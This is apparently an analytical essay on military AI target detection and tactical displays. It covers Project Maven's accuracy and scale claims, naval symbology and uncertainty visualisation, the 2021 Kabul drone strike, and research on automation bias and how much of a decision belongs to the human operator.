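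Both could be true of one detector. Suppose 100 vehicles pass, and the software draws boxes around 80 of them and around 120 rocks and shadows. Its *recall*, the share of vehicles it found, is 80 percent. Only 80 of its 200 boxes are right, so its *precision* is 40 percent. "Accuracy" could refer to either number or to something else, and the press reports don't define it.

The best-known comparison with people has the same weakness. Soldiers scored 84 percent for tanks and Maven scored 60 percent, according to Nordot. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same numbers, but for objects in general, and says the people were analysts who worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. Neither account includes false detections or a human score in snow.

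Even taken at face value, the comparison doesn't show that people should do the work alone. If people and software made unrelated mistakes, together they would miss only 0.16 × 0.40 of the tanks, or about 6 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because a tank under a tree is hard for both to spot. And if analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the pictures, they find about 8 of every 100 tanks, while software that checks every picture finds 60.

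Those numbers date from early 2024 at the latest, and image recognition has improved since. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking among the objectives Maven has helped to achieve, but gives no figures. The only public comparison between Maven and people is therefore old, and 60 percent is not a reliable score for the system now in service.

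### Speed and scale in 2025 and 2026

The name Maven now refers to both NGA Maven, the set of detectors, and Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that maps their detections along with much other information. According to Bateman and Manson, the platform takes in about 179 data feeds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists computer-vision detections as one of its functions, alongside target management and generative AI.

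NGA Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, the agency's director said at a conference (Breaking Defense, 2025). By March 2026 it had more than 30,000 and was producing millions of detections, according to testimony to Congress (Markham, 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). Maven Smart System has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon figure reported in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command uses the platform.

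The claimed gains are large. Markham, the NGA's deputy director, said that commands had cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by up to 80 percent in some cases. Analysts sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Probasco found that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Most of these figures come from people who run or use the system, and the 80 percent figure is a best result, not a typical one. Some of the savings may also come from moving messages and approvals onto one platform rather than from the detectors. Still, these caveats probably don't account for all of the reduction in staff from 2,000 to 20.

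Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. If the 20 members of a cell divided the decisions among themselves and did nothing else, they could spend 72 seconds on each.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind it might be unable to keep up. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, credits large language models with raising capacity from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, and warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

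None of this measures how well the detectors work. The language models speed up the work that comes after the detectors have found objects in pictures. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often fails to apply to another, and the same is true of praise. A high count of targets struck shows that the whole process is fast, but the count would be just as high if some of the labels were wrong.

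### What lies behind the marker

Maven's users can sometimes check a detection against the picture it came from. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a target. Soldiers confirmed from the same pictures that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. Probasco likewise describes software that highlights pictures for an analyst to review.

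People who receive a detection later get less help from the image behind it. Maven's first chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted a white dot on a map that a user could click to get a coordinate to aim at. *Project Maven*, an encyclopedia article, reports that yellow boxes on the Maven display outline potential targets and blue ones mark friendly forces or areas that forces must not strike. Kraus notes that in 2022 the Americans passed "points of interest" to Ukraine, which often consisted of an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. On some days they passed 70, and on one day 267. A Ukrainian officer with only those three items could send a drone to look, but couldn't judge how good the original detection was.

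Even the shape of an algorithm's mark can affect what operators see. In Somalia, the developers had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering the person with a blob, which could have hidden a weapon on the shoulder. During one raid there, the algorithm marked someone in the bushes whom none of the screeners had seen. With a box, the screeners could then look for themselves.

Anneken and colleagues propose a submarine display that warns the user when the classifier's confidence is too low. The user can also open heatmaps that show which parts of the picture raised each score. For the fishing boat, the heatmap highlights the harpoon. In a second design, for guarding a camp, an officer can click on a detected event for details and watch live close-up video. Both designs are drawings of possible systems, so they can't show whether officers would open the heatmaps under pressure.

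Access to pictures helps analysts find objects that the software missed only if they also look at pictures it did not mark. They are becoming less likely to do so. The volume of data reaching the NGA will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (Bredenkamp, 2026), and analysts already use automatic detection to decide what to examine first. If the software marks 60 of 100 tanks and the other 40 are in unmarked pictures, analysts who examine only marked pictures can find at most 60.

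### Categories chosen in advance

Suchman, a scholar of technology and war, argues that military claims of precision confuse whether a weapon hits what someone aimed it at with whether that person or object was a legitimate target. Better accuracy wouldn't fix this problem. Maven's first training set had 150,000 images that people had labelled by hand in 38 categories, which determined in advance what the software could report. The Pentagon didn't publish the list, and Suchman asks what could possibly define one reported example, an "ISIS pickup truck".

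The objection is much stronger for some categories than for others. Anyone with the picture can check the label "pickup truck", but the image can't establish that the truck belongs to ISIS. A detector trained on "ISIS" labels would learn whatever the labelled trucks had in common, perhaps a mounted gun or just the region where the drones were flying. The gap between the visible class and the military judgement was small for tanks in a column heading towards Kyiv, but it is much wider for a man walking near a road in a country where fighters wear no uniform.

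Suchman cites a count of 3,341 people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015 to show how poorly the United States identified its targets. Only 52 were known high-value targets, and 2,565 were classed as "other". The numbers suggest that a detector trained to reproduce the judgements behind those strikes would also have reproduced a great deal of uncertainty. They are not evidence against image detectors, because people chose those targets before Maven existed.

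Supporters of Maven draw the opposite conclusion from human error. After a US drone strike that didn't use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the project's team wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google hadn't delayed the technology. Kraus reports this claim and the doubts of a Google engineer, who complained that people who promise to save lives never specify how. A detector might have marked a child whom the drone's crew overlooked, or it might equally have labeled the car correctly as a "vehicle" without changing the crew's mistaken belief about the driver. Suchman acknowledges that people misread what they see in war and that others use this to justify automation, but denies that anyone could specify such situations in an algorithm. That seems too strong for finding people in a picture, which software can do, but about right for judging what they intend.

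In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) warn about how the Pentagon treats such failures. They found a recurring pattern in its calls for research proposals that they call "one small problem": the Pentagon praises recent progress, admits that a difficulty remains, and uses the difficulty to justify more funding. Most engineering proposals probably read like that, and sometimes the money solves the problem. More training pictures can help a detector find tanks in snow, but they won't show which drivers of pickup trucks are fighters.

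The categories matter more once commanders search by them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that users of the combined Maven and Claude system can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. A weather radar mislabeled as military would appear on such a list, and a type of radar missing from the training data might not appear at all.

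## What a display symbol drops, and whether restoring it helps

A ship's screen may show 50 tracks or more, too many for an officer to read a page about each. The display therefore reduces everything the system has inferred about a track to a mark a few millimetres across. This leaves out clutter, but also evidence the officer would need to doubt the mark.

### From track to mark

The US Navy's AN/UYQ-21 consoles, used on warships in the 1980s and 1990s, drew symbols on the same cathode ray tube as the radar's raw video. The ship's computer chose a symbol from a fixed set, calculated its position on a grid and sent a digital message to a symbol generator. The console then diverted the electron beam from the radar sweep, moved to the symbol's position with the beam off, and traced the shape from the generator's signals.

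Naval symbols of that period used a circle for a friendly track, a diamond for a hostile one and a square for an unknown one. The whole shape marked a ship, the top half an aircraft and the bottom half a submarine. A line from the centre showed the track's course, and a longer line meant a higher speed.

Other systems used other codes. In 1969 Davis complained that designers kept giving old shapes new meanings, and cited an earlier finding that operators under time pressure had trouble when a code reversed a meaning. Choosing shapes that people can tell apart is also difficult. In one experiment Davis reviewed, people saw 20 shapes one at a time for half a second each, and did so badly with a modified plus sign that the researchers advised against using it. The same researchers then mixed it with circles, squares and triangles in a simulated display of 40 symbols, and people located it fastest,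 probably because it was the only open figure among closed ones.

Two standards have since defined most of the vocabulary. NATO derived its APP-6A from an early edition of the American MIL-STD-2525. The current American edition, the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022), is 765 pages long, and NATO's is APP-06 E (NATO, 2023).

The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), the previous American edition, replaced a catalogue of finished symbols with parts that software assembles:

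- The *frame* gives the identity by its shape and colour, such as a red diamond for hostile or a green square for neutral. An air track's frame is open at the bottom.
- The *icon* inside the frame gives the classification, such as a fighter or a tanker, and *modifiers* above and below it add detail.
- *Amplifiers* around the frame give further facts in text or lines, including height and a line for course and speed.

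Computers exchange the core of the symbol as a 20-digit code. One digit gives the allegiance (pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect or hostile), but none of the digits records how sure the system was.

Even the colour rules can remove information. Under the 2008 edition, a display could fill civilian symbols with purple to distinguish them from military ones, but suspect and hostile tracks had to stay red. An airliner that came under suspicion would lose its civilian colour just when an officer most needed to see it, although its icon could still mark it as civil.

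### One track, as the computer holds it and as the screen shows it

Imagine track 4107, an aircraft about 60 kilometres from the ship.

| | In the computer | In a basic symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Typical error of 100 metres in range and half a degree in bearing | A single point |
| Last detection | 20 seconds ago, with prediction since then | A symbol that moves smoothly |
| Motion | 200 metres per second, give or take 15; heading 240 degrees, give or take 8 | One line |
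| Sources | Own radar, one bearing on a radar emission, no IFF reply | Nothing |
| Identity | Hostile 55%, neutral 40%, friendly 5% | A red diamond, open at the bottom |
| Classification | Fighter 60%, business jet 40% | A fighter icon |

The missing position error matters least. A bearing error of half a degree at 60 kilometres is 524 metres. If the errors follow bell curves, an ellipse that extends 2.45 times the typical error in each direction contains the aircraft 95 percent of the time. Here, that ellipse would be about 490 metres long in range and 2,570 metres across. On a screen 40 centimetres wide that covers 400 kilometres, it would measure half a millimetre by 2.6 millimetres and disappear under the symbol. Showing the ellipse helps only when the operator zooms in or the system's position estimate is poor.

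The age of the last detection makes a bigger difference. The symbol has moved 4 kilometres since then on prediction alone, yet it looks the same as one that the radar updated a second ago. If the aircraft can fly at up to 300 metres per second, it could be anywhere within 6 kilometres of where the radar last detected it, and after a minute anywhere within 18. The 2014 standard has an amplifier that shows this area, called a *farthest-on circle*. It also provides an ellipse for an uncertain position, and a line for a contact whose bearing is known but whose range isn't. A display's designers or crew decide whether it shows these.

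The standard's graphic amplifiers include nothing comparable for identity, so a track that is 55 percent likely to be hostile can look the same as one that is 99 percent likely. If a screen shows ten of each, an average of 4.6 of the 20 symbols will be wrong, 4.5 of them among the less certain ten. An officer who can't tell the groups apart can at best treat every track as 77 percent likely to be hostile, which is too low for half of them and much too high for the rest. Labelling the less certain ten "suspect" would help if the officer notices the difference between two kinds of red symbol.

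When ships share tracks over a network, the symbol can also hide how many of them have their own evidence. Suppose one ship's evidence raises the probability that a track is hostile from 50 to 80 percent. Equally good, independent evidence from two more ships would raise it to 98 percent. If those two ships merely received the first ship's label over the network, the probability is still 80 percent, but all three screens show the same red diamond, and three officers can sincerely confirm it to each other.

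A better screen can't fix this if the computer has already discarded the evidence. The military calls a display shared by several commands a *common operational picture*. Costa, Chang and colleagues object in *High-Level Fusion* that defining it as a display draws attention to processing and graphics and away from how the computer represents the things behind the data. They write that, in practice, systems often simply overwrite old knowledge with new "finished" knowledge. They want the shared picture to keep alternative hypotheses, including whether a report is a false alarm and which object produced it. Their proposal is mathematical and includes no trial with operators, but it identifies a precondition for the remedies below. The computer has to store the 40 percent chance that track 4107 is a neutral aircraft before a screen can display it.

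### Showing how sure the system is

Laboratory tests suggest that people can use displayed uncertainty, although the gains depend on the format and the task. Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, had people locate a target and decide when to fire in a simulated submarine task. People made better decisions with an ellipse around the target's likely position than with a verbal description of the uncertainty, but mainly on problems of medium difficulty. A plausible reason is that people need no help with easy problems, and in very hard ones the ellipse may be too large to act on.

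In *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) blurred the symbol itself to show uncertainty about a contact's identity. They first checked that people could rank icons from clearly hostile to clearly friendly by how degraded they looked. In a simulated task of identifying radar contacts, they then compared degraded icons alone, degraded icons with a printed probability, and ordinary icons with a printed probability. People given only degraded icons did better than the other groups on some measures and as well on the rest, so adding the printed number to degraded icons did not help in that task. However, blurring conflicts with the aim of making symbols easy to tell apart, and the result may not carry over to a crowded screen.

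In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) studied the reliability of a combat identification aid for infantry. This kind of aid works like IFF, with a device on the soldier's rifle that queries a transponder on another soldier's helmet. As with IFF, a target that doesn't reply may not be an enemy. The aid's reliability depends on how many of the silent targets are enemies, which the signal doesn't show.

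The researchers built four displays that showed the target's identity and the aid's reliability. They showed reliability as a pie chart or a mesh of randomly scattered coloured cells, either in the same figure as the identity or in a separate one. In the first experiment, participants engaged targets in a combat simulation. They relied on the aid more appropriately when one figure showed both identity and reliability, and they distinguished targets better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In the second experiment, participants looked briefly at still scenes, and the benefit for distinguishing targets appeared only when the aid was less reliable.

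Whether reliability information helps can therefore depend on where the designer puts it. A soldier with a separate reliability gauge has to look away from the target and combine two readings. These experiments differ from work in an operations room because a rifle aid concerns one target at a time and the experimenters knew its true reliability. A percentage on a warship's screen would be only as good as the estimates behind it, and a badly calibrated 95 percent could do more harm than a plain red diamond.

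A single percentage also doesn't show how much evidence there is. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory, separates several problems that a percentage combines: imprecise evidence, doubt about which object the evidence belongs to, conflicting sources, and the possibility that the true answer is not on the list. The transferable belief model can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them.

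Suppose the evidence on one track supports "hostile" with a weight of 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 goes to "hostile, neutral or friendly" because nothing distinguishes among them further. To get a probability to bet on, the method splits that 0.4 equally among the three, which gives hostile 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.73. On a second track, plentiful but contradictory evidence puts 0.73 on hostile and 0.13 each on neutral and friendly. Both tracks would appear as "hostile, 73%", although the first needs another look from any available sensor and the second needs someone to find out which source is wrong. The article calls for automated identification to convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its user. That is a good aim, but three separate quantities beside every symbol would be a lot to read.

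### Showing where the radar is looking

An empty part of the screen can mean either that the radar searched there and found nothing or that it didn't search there. *Direct Perception Displays for Military Radar-Based Air Surveillance* (Witt, Grandt and Küttelwesch, 2009) describes this ambiguity aboard the German Navy's class 124 frigates. Their long-range radar, SMART-L, can detect a large aircraft at about 400 kilometres, but the crew may restrict it to certain sectors, partly to avoid revealing the ship by its transmissions. One officer sets the sectors and another judges threats from the resulting picture. The existing display didn't show the sector settings, so the second officer had to be told them and remember them.

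The researchers drew the active sectors on the compass ring around the tactical picture. In their example, the radar covers 10 to 80 degrees and 275 to 290 degrees, a total of 85 degrees out of 360. The other three-quarters of the screen has no radar tracks because the radar isn't transmitting there. A passive receiver has picked up three emissions between 100 and 140 degrees, one from a hostile radar at 118 degrees. The officer can see at once why these contacts have a bearing but no range.

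Coverage is easy to show because the system already has the settings and the ring takes up little space. But the radar can still miss an aircraft in a covered sector that is too distant, too slow or too close to a stronger echo. The researchers also wanted to show how complete, accurate and up to date the data were, but SMART-L did not supply that information.

Their second idea was a small diagram for each aircraft, with spokes for distance, height, speed, course, IFF and radar emissions. Software compares each value with a range the crew has defined as normal and joins the values into a figure. A symmetrical figure means the contact is not critical, while a bulge on one spoke shows the officer which attribute is unusual. In the published example, one aircraft's radar emissions make its figure lopsided. The diagram restores the reason for concern, which a red diamond leaves out.

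The figure can mislead. A hostile aircraft that copies an airliner's speed, height and transponder code produces a reassuringly regular shape, and one cause can produce several bulges, as when a single radio fault accounts for three warning signs. Witt and colleagues report that in several evaluations their displays were significantly more effective and efficient than those on German ships, and that users found them easier to use. They don't give the number of participants, the task or the error rates. The argument for the coverage display is strong and the argument for the diagram is somewhat weaker, but neither has data to show a measured benefit.

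### Putting the echo or the image back

If a display showed raw radar video under each symbol, an operator could spot a coasting track because its symbol would have no echo beneath it. The AN/UYQ-21 drew symbols between radar sweeps, so operators could make this comparison on one screen. The USS Mahan recordings suggest caution about raw video, but that study compared manual with automatic tracking. It doesn't show whether video helps an operator check a symbol that software has already drawn.

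The modern variant usually does the reverse, laying the radar's tracks over a camera picture. *Augmented vision* (Johnson, 2018) describes one such product for coastal surveillance. The radar detects a boat and points the camera at it. Software then calculates where the boat should appear in the picture and draws its speed, course and any AIS data there. The operator can compare the label "small boat" with the camera's image of the boat, which wouldn't be possible with raw radar video.

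However, the label has to appear on the right boat. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 5 degrees, a bearing error of half a degree moves the label by 192 pixels. If the camera zooms in until the picture covers 1 degree, the same error moves it by 960 pixels, half the width of the picture. In a crowded harbour, the label could easily appear on a neighbouring boat. Johnson, the technical director of the company that sells the software, says the overlay improves decisions and reduces mental effort, but offers no trial to support this.

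### Eight hours of video over Kabul

Operators can misread a clear picture. On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation from Kabul, a US drone strike killed three men and seven children, all civilians, after a team had watched one car on video for about eight hours. General Kenneth McKenzie, the regional commander, described the sequence of events in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

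Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and well over 100 Afghans. In the 36 hours before the strike, American leaders in Kabul and the strike cell, the team that ran the operation, received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of which conflicted. A recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. That is among the most common cars in Kabul, so a match was weak evidence by itself. Other intelligence pointed to a particular compound, and as many as six MQ-9 Reaper drones watched it that morning.

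A white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. The car picked up another man with a bag at 9:05 and reached a second compound at 9:35. The military later learned that this compound included an office of the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. At 11:19 three men unloaded bags and jugs from the car. At about the same time, a sensitive source indicated that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.

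The car stopped at an office building and returned to the aid office at 2 p.m., where men loaded it with items the strike cell took for explosives. It left at 3:47 with four men aboard and dropped off three of them at different places. At 4:51 it backed into a yard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. A man walked up to it, and the cell took him for an accomplice. A Hellfire missile hit the car at 4:53.

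The cell reported two adult men at the scene and a second explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car had carried a bomb. Investigators later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most probably caused the fireball. After reports of civilian deaths, the cell reviewed its footage and found partly hidden figures moving in the yard.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then reviewed the strike independently and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. His report is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it. The car, its driver and its contents had posed no risk to American forces. Said found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors", confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

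*‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives more detail from Said's remarks to reporters. The bomber on 26 August had used a computer bag, so when the cell saw men exchange one, it looked sinister. Said thought the intelligence was probably correct but had been wrongly linked to that house and that car. People made the same kind of mistake here that a tracker makes when it assigns a plot to the wrong aircraft. The support team operating the drones could pass its doubts or observations to the cell only through a chat window.

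The video also showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. CBS News reported that nobody saw the child at the time, and Said thought analysts could easily have missed the child, according to The Washington Times (2021). Six drones filming for the full eight hours would have produced 48 hours of video, and the child appeared near the end, when the cell was watching for a bomber.

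The official account has gaps. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises the narrowness of the findings and Said's repeated advice not to generalise from a "very unique" strike. McKenzie said that the strike wasn't rushed, but also that the team had no time to establish the driver's normal pattern of life. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) recounts that in January 2023 the newspaper published 66 redacted pages from an earlier Central Command inquiry, obtained through a lawsuit. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* relays the newspaper's reading that "assumptions and biases" drove the strike and that the military knew within hours that children had died. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of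 the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) remains classified.

The Kabul strike is strong evidence against the idea that people judge well as long as they can see the original image. It is less informative about radar symbols, because the video accurately showed a white car and men loading things into it. The cell misjudged what the men were doing, and a sharper camera would not have corrected that. A display of rival explanations might have helped more, because the car's movements that day also fitted a man driving colleagues to and from work, and every stop that looked like reconnaissance could have counted as evidence for that explanation too. Said's review recommended procedures against confirmation bias, but the public summary doesn't describe them.

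The footage did have one advantage over a symbol, because investigators could replay it and find the child. A record containing only symbols would have shown the cell's count of two adult men.

### Workload, training and time

Anything added to a screen makes it more crowded. Davis cites researchers who warned in the 1960s of "severe penalties in accuracy" when a display holds too much, and who advised using as few symbols as possible. Fletcher, who studies human factors in naval warfare, expects symbols to keep overlapping on current and future tactical displays, and recommends testing ways to separate them that still let people understand the picture. Ellipses, circles and confidence figures would add to the overlap, especially where many aircraft fly close together, which is also where tracks are most likely to swap.

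Reading takes time as well. If a confidence figure takes one second to read, 50 tracks take 50 seconds, and an aircraft at 250 metres per second covers 12.5 kilometres in that time. A crew with 90 seconds before a missile arrives would use a sixth of that time by opening a details window on three tracks for five seconds each. Showing details only on request avoids crowding the display, but an officer will mostly request them for tracks that already look doubtful, and track 4107 does not look doubtful.

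Designers can underestimate how much training operators need to use raw video and probability displays. Early radar operators learned to read echoes because they had nothing else, and they practised on every watch. An operator who works with symbols all year and switches on raw video only in an emergency will probably read it badly. Probability displays need practice too, since an officer has to learn that "hostile, 60%" will be wrong four times in ten even when the system is working properly. If a navy added these features without running exercises in which the symbols are sometimes wrong, its displays would be more cluttered and its operators would benefit little.

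A simpler option is to mark only the exceptions. If the display flags tracks whose last detection is more than 15 seconds old, or whose identity is less than 80 percent certain, an officer with 50 tracks may have five to examine. Somebody still has to choose those limits, and a track at 81 percent with a detection 14 seconds old would carry no flag.

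## How people decide with inferred detections

How much weight an operator should give a flag beside a track depends on how rare threats are as well as on how good the software is. Suppose a ship's software flags 95 percent of real threats and 5 percent of all other tracks, and one track in 100 is a threat. Out of 10,000 tracks, it flags 95 of the 100 threats and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 95 of the 590 flagged tracks, or about 16 percent, are threats. An officer who thinks of the software as "95 percent accurate" could easily expect the share to be closer to 95 percent.

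Suppose the officer now checks each flagged track with a camera, and says "threat" for 80 percent of threats and 20 percent of other tracks. The officer says "threat" for 76 of the 95 flagged threats and 99 of the 495 other flagged tracks. When the software and the officer both call a track a threat, they are right in 76 cases out of 175, or about 43 percent.

The rise from 16 to 43 percent depends on the officer and the software making unrelated mistakes. If the officer opens a data window and reads the same speed, height and heading that the software used, tracks that the software misclassified will probably mislead the officer too. In the extreme case, the officer agrees with all 590 flags and the figure stays at 16 percent. If the officer's verdict repeats the software's half the time and is independent the other half, the figure is about 22 percent. The officer may feel equally sure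 in all these cases, because each time they looked at the track and found that it fitted.

### How much evidence an alert replaces

A 16 percent chance of a threat can still justify acting. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar engineering, gives the strength of evidence that a person should require before treating a track as a threat:

required ratio = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

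where p is the probability of a threat before the person looks. If both mistakes cost the same, an officer without the software should require evidence that favours a threat by 99 to one. After a flag, 5.2 to one is enough, while an unflagged track calls for about 1,900 to one. A camera check worth four to one therefore falls short even for a flagged track. But if missing a threat costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the requirement after a flag drops to 0.52 to one, and the officer should act unless the camera points the other way by about two to one.

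An officer who acts on a flag that turns out to be false hasn't necessarily trusted the software too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence contradicts it. To recognise it, an observer has to know what the other evidence was and how much it should have counted. Experiments that only count how often people follow advice can't identify this bias.

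### Acting on alerts and relaxing in silence

People can depend on an aid when it alerts or when it stays silent. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, call the first *compliance* and the second *reliance*. A compliant operator quickly leaves other work to respond to an alarm. A reliant operator works on other tasks while the system is silent, expecting it to warn of any problem. The two are somewhat independent, so an operator can ignore most alarms and still trust that silence means there is no problem.

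False alarms mainly damage compliance. With the software above, about one officer in six would find that the first ten flags were all false. Such an officer may reasonably start to respond more slowly, including to real threats. Misses mainly damage reliance. An officer who learns that the software missed a threat may start checking the 9,410 unflagged tracks, which include five threats. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take 26 hours.

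The separation isn't complete, because an officer who has seen many false alarms may also stop trusting the system when it gives no alarm. Some evidence suggests that false alarms do more harm than misses overall. One likely reason is that operators find out about nearly all the false alarms they investigate but may never learn of a miss.

A system can therefore get much worse without its users noticing. Suppose bad weather cuts the share of threats that the software flags from 95 to 50 percent and leaves the false alarms unchanged. Out of 10,000 tracks, it now misses 50 threats instead of 5, but the total number it flags only falls from 590 to 545, and officers could easily mistake that small drop for a quiet day.

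A designer can protect compliance, meaning officers' readiness to act on a flag, by raising the threshold for flagging a track. If the software then flags 80 percent of threats and 1 percent of other tracks, it produces 179 flags, and 45 percent of them are real. Officers would probably take these flags more seriously. But the software now misses 20 threats instead of 5, so relaxing when it shows no flag is about four times as risky. Officers who trust the new system more because its flags are more often right may well relax more too.

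### What a marker does to the rest of the picture

Reliance on automated detection can also affect what people see in an image. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched the terrain for camouflaged targets. The display marked some targets with cues that were correct either 100 or 75 percent of the time. The cues helped people detect targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected ones, an effect called *attentional tunnelling*. Less reliable cues reduced both the benefit and the tunnelling.

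Yeh's (2000) doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, describes the same pattern for unexpected targets that appeared together with a cued object. People detected more of these targets when the cueing was only partly reliable, presumably because they had learned to keep looking after they found the cued object. Designers therefore face a trade-off, since a better cue helps people find the targets it marks but can make them worse at finding the rest. Exercises could include unmarked targets often enough for operators to expect them, without making the cue less accurate.

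Yeh and Wickens found that people relied more on reliable cues when the terrain looked more realistic. The added detail did not make the cues more accurate, so a realistic display might lead people to rely on a detector more than its accuracy justifies.

The same problem has appeared with newer equipment. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search for objects while a head-mounted display showed cues, such as an arrow towards the target. The cues that helped most when they were right also led people to follow them more blindly when they were wrong.

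According to press reports on Maven, soldiers recognised 84 percent of tanks and the software recognised 60 percent. These figures show how much tunnelling would make a team find fewer tanks with cueing than without it. Suppose the software correctly marks 60 of 100 tanks and analysts accept all those marks. If they still find 84 percent of the other 40, the total is about 94. If the marks distract them so much that they find fewer than 60 percent of the other 40, the total falls below the 84 they would have found alone, though cueing might still save time.

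Combat identification aids for infantry pose a harder problem because the soldier has to interpret a target's failure to reply. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use a simulated aid at different levels of reliability and told half of them how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how far people shifted their readiness to shoot. If four in five targets that don't reply are enemies, instead of two in three, the odds that such a target is an enemy double from 2:1 to 4:1, and a soldier should need half as much visual evidence to shoot. People who were told the reliability adjusted more appropriately than those who had to learn it from experience.

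*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian defence research on combat identification aids, reports that users' trust in an aid guided how they used it but did not necessarily match its reliability. This suggests that it is worth telling soldiers how reliable an aid is. In the field, however, reliability depends on the mix of people in front of the soldier, which armies do not control as the experimenters did.

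### Measuring the human share of a decision

When an officer presses the button but nearly always follows the software, it is hard to say how much of the decision is the officer's. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of what they call causal responsibility, the person's unique contribution to the outcome. Legal or moral blame is a separate matter. For a system that sorts objects into two classes, the measure is

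human share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X),

where Y is the software's classification and X is the person's decision. H is *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable something is. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each outcome by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. A choice that always comes out the same way has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X|Y) is the unpredictability that remains in the person's decision once the software's classification is known. If the classification fully determines what the person does, nothing remains and the share is zero.

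In a hypothetical set of 100 tracks, the software labels 50 as targets and 50 as harmless. The officer engages 45 of the tracks labeled as targets and 5 of those labeled as harmless.

| | Officer engages | Officer holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Software: target | 45 | 5 |
| Software: harmless | 5 | 45 |

The software's classifications (Y) and the officer's decisions (X) each split evenly, so H(Y) and H(X) are both 1 bit. The four combinations have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, which give a joint entropy H(X,Y) of 1.47 bits. The human share is therefore (1.47 − 1)/1, or 47 percent.

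This officer disagreed with the software in only one case out of ten, so the share isn't the proportion of decisions that a person changes. If the officer disagreed with it in one case out of 100, the share would be about 8 percent. The measure also doesn't show whether an officer was right to disagree, since one who ignored the software and tossed a coin for each track would have a share of 100 percent.

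In the ship example, an officer who acts only when the camera confirms a flag has a share of about 41 percent. An officer who looks but always accepts the software's verdict acts on all 590 flags and has a share of zero, even though he or she checked and approved each one.

Douer and Meyer then calculated what share of the decision a perfectly rational person would have. They described the person and the machine by *sensitivity*, the distance between the average reading for a target and the average for a harmless object, measured in standard deviations. In their example, one object in five is a target. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the person's share falls below 20 percent, and above three times it is close to zero. When the machine's sensitivity is less than a third of the person's, nearly all of the decision is the person's. When the person and the machine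 are equally sensitive, the person's share is 40 to 60 percent if both are good judges and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor ones.

The human share can rise when the person and the machine weigh mistakes differently. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, the share is below 10 percent when both weigh mistakes the same way. It rises to between 40 and 50 percent when one requires evidence more than ten times as strong as the other does, because the person can no longer simply accept the machine's output. This might happen when an air-defence crew knows its system's wartime settings and thinks they are too aggressive.

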